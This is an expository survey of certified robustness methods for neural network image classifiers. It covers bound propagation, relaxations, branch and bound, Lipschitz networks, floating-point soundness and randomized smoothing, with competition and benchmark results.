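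General solvers are too slow for large networks. Linear bound propagation, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, is faster. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with a straight line above or below it, depending on the sign of its weight, until only the input remains and $h(x)\ge Ax+d$. Over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, the right side is at least $Ax_0+d-\epsilon\|A\|_1$, where $\|A\|_1$ is the same sum of absolute weights that set the worst case for a linear classifier.

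The line below a ReLU may have any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example, the bound becomes $-0.3+(0.5-2\alpha)x$. Its minimum is −0.8 with a slope of 0, −1.8 with a slope of 1, and −0.3 with a slope of 0.25, which matches the linear program's bound. Modern verifiers tune these slopes by gradient ascent.

No slope gives a bound better than −0.3, however. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a single ReLU over its range, so no method that relaxes neurons one at a time can improve on this bound. Salman and colleagues (2019) named this limit the convex relaxation barrier, after showing that many published methods were versions of the same linear program. Relaxing several neurons together can give a tighter bound. The example's two neurons share one input, and the smallest convex set around their joint values gives the exact minimum of 0.2. Describing such sets for many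 neurons takes far more inequalities, so current verifiers add only some of them, as cutting planes, where they help.

Semidefinite relaxation is another way to address the barrier. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$ satisfies $a\ge0$, $a\ge z$ and $a(a-z)=0$, and the last condition involves products of variables. Raghunathan and colleagues (2018) collect all such products in one matrix. An exact solution would require this matrix to have rank one, which is not a convex condition, so they require only that it be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues). Because the matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, the relaxation can capture the fact that two neurons are never large at the same time.

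According to Anderson and colleagues, this raised the share of certified MNIST images by "over 80%" for PGD-trained networks at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1. If they mean percentage points, as seems likely, the linear relaxation had certified fewer than one image in five. The advantage isn't universal, since the basic semidefinite relaxation also gives −0.3 on the small example. The method is also computationally demanding, because a network with 10,000 neurons needs a matrix with 100 million entries. According to the survey, bound propagation combined with splitting had overtaken it by 2021 in speed and certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

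### Splitting the problem

Mixed-integer programming gives up convexity and solves the problem exactly. Each neuron that could be either on or off gets a switch $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$a\ge0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le u\delta,\qquad a\le z-l(1-\delta).$$

With $\delta=0$ the output must be 0, and with $\delta=1$ it must equal $z$. Allowing $\delta$ to take any value in between gives the triangle again. Tjeng and colleagues (2017) handled networks with up to 100,000 neurons with binary switches. Neurons whose input cannot change sign need no switch, so the difficulty depends less on the size of the network than on how many neurons do need one. In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination of switches.

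The alternative is to divide the input set and relax each piece separately. Splitting the example's input set at 0 makes both neurons exactly linear on each side. The minimum is 0.2 on both halves, which completes the proof.

The position of the cut matters. If the cut is at 0.5, the second neuron is still undecided on the piece from −1 to 0.5, and the bound is −0.13. The triangle's largest error for a neuron is $-lu/(u-l)$, reached where the neuron's input is zero, so a cut through that point removes the error altogether. With many neurons, one cut cannot pass through all those points. Anderson, Ma, Li and Sojoudi (2020), from the survey's group, therefore derived an upper limit on the total error of the linear relaxation and a formula for the split that minimizes this limit. Ma and Sojoudi (2021) designed a sequence of splits for the semidefinite relaxation. With a formula, the verifier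 doesn't have to try out cuts, but the split with the smallest worst-case error may not be the one that completes a particular proof.

Dividing the input range works well when a network has few inputs. The small ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have five each. When researchers first verified their properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case. But halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would create $2^{784}$ pieces, so for images verifiers usually split a neuron's behavior into "on" and "off" cases instead.

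This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each case, discards the case if the bound proves robustness, and otherwise splits it again. It stops when no cases are left, it finds a real counterexample, or time runs out. β-CROWN, a 2021 method that the survey highlights, uses adjustable multipliers to include the on-or-off conditions in bound propagation, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

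### Networks trained to be certified

A verifier can prove robustness only where the network is robust, and ordinary networks have little robustness to prove. Shi and colleagues note that without robust training, verification is impossible except at much smaller radii. PGD training makes the network robust on more images but does not make the bounds tight. Certified training does both by including a bound, such as the interval bound, in the loss, so that the network learns weights for which quickly computed bounds are accurate.

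Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six such networks for the 2026 competition. Their loss combines an attack with interval bounds. He then gave α,β-CROWN, the successor of β-CROWN, 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The results for four of the networks, as Ladner and colleagues report them, are:

| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
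|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Making a network provably robust greatly reduces its accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen's network is about 36 points less accurate on clean images than RobustBench's leading model, and its certified accuracy is about 40 points below that model's accuracy under AutoAttack. Part of that gap is real vulnerability that AutoAttack misses or that certified training fails to remove, and part comes from keeping the network simple enough to analyze.

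In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but so many of its cases timed out that it may be the more robust of the two. If every unfinished case were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. Complete verification always ends in a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Kaulen calls it a major computational bottleneck for further progress in certified training, and he used this to argue for including the networks as a benchmark. The competition's results fit his argument. The winning tool settled 38 of the 60 cases he selected, many of which he chose for their difficulty.

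### Beyond ReLU, and up to ImageNet

The survey's third open problem is to find optimization-based certificates for activations other than ReLU that are tight enough to be useful and fast enough for large benchmarks such as ImageNet. ReLU is convenient because splitting it at 0 leaves two straight pieces. A sigmoid or a sine is still curved after a split, and 0 may be a bad place to split it.

GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, picks the cut that leaves the smallest area between the lines above and below the curve. It computes the best cuts in advance and stores them in a table, which takes one or two minutes for a simple activation and about 12 minutes for a transformer. To decide which neuron to split, it uses saved linear bounds to estimate the gain. It also handles multiplication and division, which transformers need.

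Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255, after removing the images that basic bounds could prove robust and those that PGD could attack successfully. For a network with sine activations and 100 neurons per layer, splitting raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100 hard cases. With GeLU, an activation common in language models, the number rose from 44 to 82. For one small vision transformer, it rose from 3 to 72 out of a possible 92. The gains were smaller for larger networks, with only 22 proofs for a sine network with 500 neurons per layer.

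GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won both tracks of the 2026 competition, as it had won in 2025 according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 97% of the winner's score, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN's results on the larger and more varied networks were uneven:

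| Network and task | Parameters | Main nonlinear operations | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | ReLU, maximum | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | ReLU | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | ReLU | 160 of 200 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, products | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | ReLU, softmax, products | 123 of 200 |

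Optimization-based proofs now extend to ImageNet, which only randomized smoothing had reached when the survey appeared. But the VGG-16 result covers only 18 properties, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel, with an average of 20 minutes allowed for each property. Measuring certified accuracy on ImageNet would require testing thousands of images and letting the attacker change every pixel.

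The transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This may be real progress, but the benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. Verifiers can now handle general activations in small networks and ImageNet-sized inputs in a ReLU network. Handling both at once, which the survey calls for, is still an open problem.

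### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A different approach is to build a network for which the proof is easy. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. When $L$ is known and both changes are measured in $\ell_2$, the prediction cannot change within the radius

$$r = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

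With $L=1$ and scores of 2.1 and 0.7, the radius is 0.99. Brau and colleagues emphasize that computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network and no solver.

The hard part is getting a small $L$. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but ten layers that can each double a change in their input give a bound of 1,024, which makes the certified radius tiny. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1, usually built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training was slow, and most such networks had at most 32 million parameters.

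Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their training rule moves each matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, adding at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors build up, so the rule restores exact orthogonality once per epoch. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some features sideways or up and down. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, such a shift (with or without a change of sign) is the only convolution that preserves all distances. On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, and accuracy kept rising as the network grew.

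LipNeXt comes closer than any verifier to the survey's goal, because it has a non-ReLU activation, deterministic certificates and ImageNet results. But the goal was to certify general networks, and LipNeXt certifies only networks of its own design. Its guarantee also covers only $\ell_2$ changes. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the size that VGG-16 takes, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 covers changing every number at once by only up to about 0.66 of one brightness level out of 255. RobustBench's ImageNet threat model allows four levels.

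*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) puts semidefinite programming to a new use, limiting a network's Lipschitz constant during training. It replaces one huge matrix condition with smaller ones on random low-dimensional subspaces, which allowed experiments on ImageNet as well as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Does a proof hold on a real computer?

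All these proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision with rounding down, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, so the order can vary between machines and even between runs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can bound the ideal network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier does not help, because the verifier would still be analyzing the ideal network. They also built networks with a hidden part that detects the precision or order of operations and then changes the network's answers. These networks are safe in their ideal form but not when deployed, and every verifier they tested failed to bound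 the deployed outputs correctly.

The attack requires someone who can tamper with the network and knows where it will run, so it is a serious concern when a model comes from an untrusted supplier. For an honestly trained network, rounding should matter only when the proven lead is close to zero. This is probably rare, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

No verifier has fully answered the objection. PyRAT's developers described their tool in 2025 as sound for floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited this claim to ordinary processors, not graphics processors. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably. The competition's organizers now check every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in another. Szász and colleagues suggest using fixed-point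 arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, so its rounding error has a known limit that a verifier could include in the proof.

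## How does it explain robustness gained by adding random noise?

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with its average answer over randomly perturbed copies of the input. The proof of robustness uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size and with any activation function. This is why smoothing was applied to ImageNet years before optimization-based verifiers were.

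### From noisy copies to a certified radius

The method starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier, which gives each class $i$ a score $g_i(x)$ between 0 and 1. To classify an input, the smoothed classifier adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to every input number, runs the base classifier on the noisy copy, and repeats this with fresh noise. It then picks the class with the highest average score,

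$$g_i^\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mu}\,[g_i(x+\varepsilon)].$$

The noise distribution $\mu$ is usually a Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every input number. If the base classifier gives only a label, the average is the probability that it picks class $i$ on a noisy copy of the input. Anderson and colleagues explain the idea as averaging out dangerous but unlikely perturbations. The noise is also far larger than the attack. For an ImageNet picture of 150,528 numbers and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has an $\ell_2$ length of about 194, while the certified radii are typically below 3.

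Let $p_1$ be the average score of the winning class and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. The survey quotes a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which guarantees that no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

alters the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With $\sigma = 0.5$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16.

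The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. All we know about the base classifier is that it gives the winning class on a share $p_1$ of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier with that share would lose the most when the cloud moves, and showed that it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For this worst case, the winning class keeps a share of

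$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the first example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the share from 0.9 to 0.75, and it takes a change of at least 0.64 to lower it to one half. The radius is also tight, because for any longer change, some base classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different smoothed answer. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the network.

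A second proof connects smoothing to the networks with bounded sensitivity. For any base classifier, $\Phi^{-1}$ of an averaged score has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$. A perturbation $\delta$ can therefore lower the top class's value by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, which gives the factor $\sigma/2$.

### Is the guarantee deterministic?

Anderson and colleagues describe smoothing as a probabilistic method with "deterministic robustness guarantees", and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses almost the same words. This is true of the theorem, but $p_1$ and $p_2$ are averages over infinitely many noisy copies, which no one can compute exactly for a large network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the theorem "population-level" for this reason. In practice, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are estimated by sampling, so the certificate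 holds only with a chosen confidence.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then replaced $p_1$ with a lower confidence bound and $p_2$ with one minus that bound. If the bound was one half or less, the procedure abstained. The chance of returning a false radius was at most 0.1% per image.

The certified radius depends considerably on the number of copies sampled. If 90% of the copies agree and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.63 with 100,000 copies, close to the exact 0.64, but only 0.38 with 100 copies. Sampling also limits the radius when all the copies agree. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound is then 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about $3.2\sigma$.

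Hu and colleagues, who build deterministic Lipschitz networks, argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate requires many more samples. The sample requirement is a smaller problem than they suggest, because in the earlier example, lowering the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies shortens the radius by less than 0.01.

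In practice, the deployed classifier also has to sample, so a user sees only an estimate of the ideal average that the certificate describes. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the ideal answer but can bring the vote close to a tie, making the classifier abstain often. Frequent abstention could itself be a failure for a controller that has to act at every step.

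The formula can also fail if someone changes the voting rule. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure. If a system discards nine in ten copies and 90% of the rest agree, the winning class has only 9% of the original cloud, and the proof applies to that 9% rather than the 90%. In one of their examples, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies in the total restores a valid certificate.

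Cohen and colleagues used the full procedure to certify 49% of 500 ImageNet test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Processing each image took 110 seconds.

### What more noise costs

A larger $\sigma$ seems to increase the radius in the formula, but the added noise also hides the object in the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images to reduce this problem, but clean accuracy still fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. The survey cites four papers suggesting that this trade-off is inherent to smoothing.

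It also reports a less obvious effect, the "shrinking phenomenon" described by Mohapatra and colleagues (2021). As $\sigma$ grows, a class's region shrinks if it is bounded or lies within a narrow cone. For example, suppose the base classifier takes one-dimensional inputs and assigns class A to those between −1 and 1 and class B to everything else. With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed classifier assigns A only to inputs between −0.93 and 0.93. With $\sigma = 1.5$, more than half of the noisy copies of even the midpoint fall in B's region, so class A disappears. Overall accuracy can hide this loss if the class is rare, which matters for safety because a rare class may be the one that a system most needs to recognize.

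### Other noise for other norms

Gaussian noise certifies robustness within an $\ell_2$ ball. The survey lists alternatives, including Laplace noise for $\ell_1$ changes and discrete noise for attacks that alter a limited number of inputs. For two classes, *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) gives an $\ell_1$ radius of $-\lambda\log(2(1-p_1))$ for Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$, and $2\lambda(p_1-\tfrac12)$ for uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

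Robustness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual one in adversarial training, is much harder to certify. Gaussian smoothing certifies an $\ell_\infty$ radius equal to its $\ell_2$ radius divided by the square root of the number of input dimensions. On ImageNet, even the $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 from the earlier example then covers changes of less than one brightness level per pixel value. The $\ell_2$ certificates of Lipschitz networks have the same limit.

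Noise can also differ between pixels. Hong and colleagues prove that any certificate for noise that is the same at every pixel carries over if the attack is measured in units of each pixel's own noise, so the certified region becomes a stretched ball. They report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher at large radii. This must be a relative gain, so the method they improved on certified at most 35% of images there. The largest ordinary ball inside the stretched region still depends on the pixel with the least noise.

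### Why not choose the noise for each input?

One noise level does not suit all inputs. In the one-dimensional example, $\sigma = 0.25$ works well at the midpoint of class A, where it certifies a radius of about 0.9. An input 5 units inside a large class could have a much larger certified radius, but $\sigma = 0.25$ cannot certify more than 0.95 with 100,000 samples. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.5 certifies a radius of about 4.8 for that input, but the smoothed classifier then never predicts class A.

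Letting $\sigma$ depend on the input breaks the simple proof, which compares a noise cloud with the same cloud moved by $\delta$. If the noise level also changes, the probabilities at $x$ no longer limit those at $x+\delta$. Anderson and colleagues describe early methods that optimized $\sigma$ for each incoming input and kept it constant nearby. Such a method has to store the noise level it assigned to each region to keep its certificates consistent. An image's classification may then depend on whether a similar image arrived earlier and fixed the noise level. An attacker could exploit this by sending inputs early.

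Súkeník and colleagues (2021) avoided the dependence on order but found a deeper obstacle, which the survey calls a curse of dimensionality. In high dimensions, nearly all samples of Gaussian noise have almost the same length, about $\sigma$ times the square root of the number of inputs. For an ImageNet picture, noise with $\sigma = 0.50$ has length 194.0, give or take 0.35, and noise with $\sigma = 0.51$ has length 197.9. The two kinds of noise hardly overlap, so a base classifier could answer differently on each. A proof that covers every possible base classifier can therefore let $\sigma$ vary only very slowly. Their method did not notably improve certified accuracy over a constant $\sigma$.

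The survey's own group made two proposals in 2022. Anderson and Sojoudi argued that the noise should suit the data distribution, and showed that such noise must vary with the input and have a nonzero mean. It can push the noisy copies in a useful direction, such as away from a nearby boundary. A fixed shift leaves the certificate valid, as Hong and colleagues confirm, but a shift that varies with the input needs a new proof. Anderson and Sojoudi's scheme handles only two classes and is optimal only up to a linear approximation of the base classifier.

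Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi went further and optimized over all maps from inputs to noise distributions, Gaussian or not. They limited how fast the distribution may change as the input changes, which is enough to derive a valid radius. The optimal distribution can be approximated by a semi-infinite linear program, which has either infinitely many variables or infinitely many constraints. They proved strong duality, so a related problem with the same optimal value can be solved instead. This makes the computation easier, but the survey does not claim that the method works at the scale of ImageNet.

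### The fourth open problem

The survey's last open problem is to optimize input-dependent noise on large datasets without heuristics such as locally constant maps. The group later tried other ways of choosing the noise. In projected smoothing, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi reduce the input to fewer dimensions before adding noise. Changes in the discarded directions then have no effect, however large, so the certified region extends far along them. The guaranteed $\ell_2$ ball need not grow, however, because an attacker can still use the remaining directions. According to Anderson's publication list, the journal version appeared in 2023, and a 2025 workshop paper with Rostermundt covers noise drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

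Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) give the most direct answer in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. They keep the locally constant map that the survey calls a heuristic, but certify that it is constant around each image. One smoothed network chooses a noise level from a short list, and a second classifies the image with that noise. Each step has its own certified radius, and the smaller of the two is the final radius. Every altered image within that radius gets the same noise level, so the ordinary theorem applies and the method doesn't need to store anything between images. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

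On CIFAR-10, the second network increases certification time by about 60%, from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per image. The ImageNet results below give certified accuracy in percent at each $\ell_2$ radius. Multiscale, by Jeong and Shin (2024), is the strongest earlier input-dependent method in the comparison. It tries several noise levels and keeps the largest that yields a certificate.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
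|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Constant noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over Multiscale at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Constant noise does better than their method at every radius in the table if one can choose $\sigma$ for that radius, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their own classifier and not the constant-noise ones. But their method covers the whole range of radii with one system. Constant noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ cannot certify anything beyond 1.6 with the 10,000 samples used here, which explains the zero in the table.

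The method's certificates are valid and it runs on ImageNet, but there it chooses between only two noise levels. It does not optimize the distribution in the survey's sense, so the fourth problem remains open.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Larger gains came from improving the base classifier. In denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, a second network removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including this combination of denoiser and classifier. The survey's section on smoothing does not discuss this approach.

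Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are trained to generate images by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps, so they can already remove the noise that smoothing adds. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe a procedure that finds the step corresponding to noise level $\sigma$, rescales the noisy image to match that step, and estimates the clean image in one pass. Running all the steps would take longer and let errors build up.

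The denoiser sometimes produces a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) call this hallucination in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. They fine-tuned the classifier only on denoised images it still recognized, because training it to give hallucinated images their original labels would teach it to mislabel them. Updating just 1% of the classifier's parameters raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2 from 29.5% to 39.4%. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead searched for the noise that misleads the denoiser most and trained the classifier on the resulting images, much as PGD training does with adversarial examples. The table compares their ImageNet results, in percent, with those of 2019.

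| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, no denoiser | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary fine-tuning | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

Certified accuracy at radius 2 has thus roughly doubled since 2019. The ranking of the leading methods is less certain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 images, so their figure of 64% has a standard error of about five points. Their only comparison on ImageNet was with Carlini and colleagues' method. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2 for DensePure, a 2022 method that denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote.

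In the same comparison, certifying one image took 36 minutes with DensePure, 26 with Carlini and colleagues' method and 3 with plain smoothing. At DensePure's speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images one after another would take about three and a half years. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. Its method calculates how the noise spreads through the network by treating the network as linear around each input, an approximation that ordinary sampling does not need.
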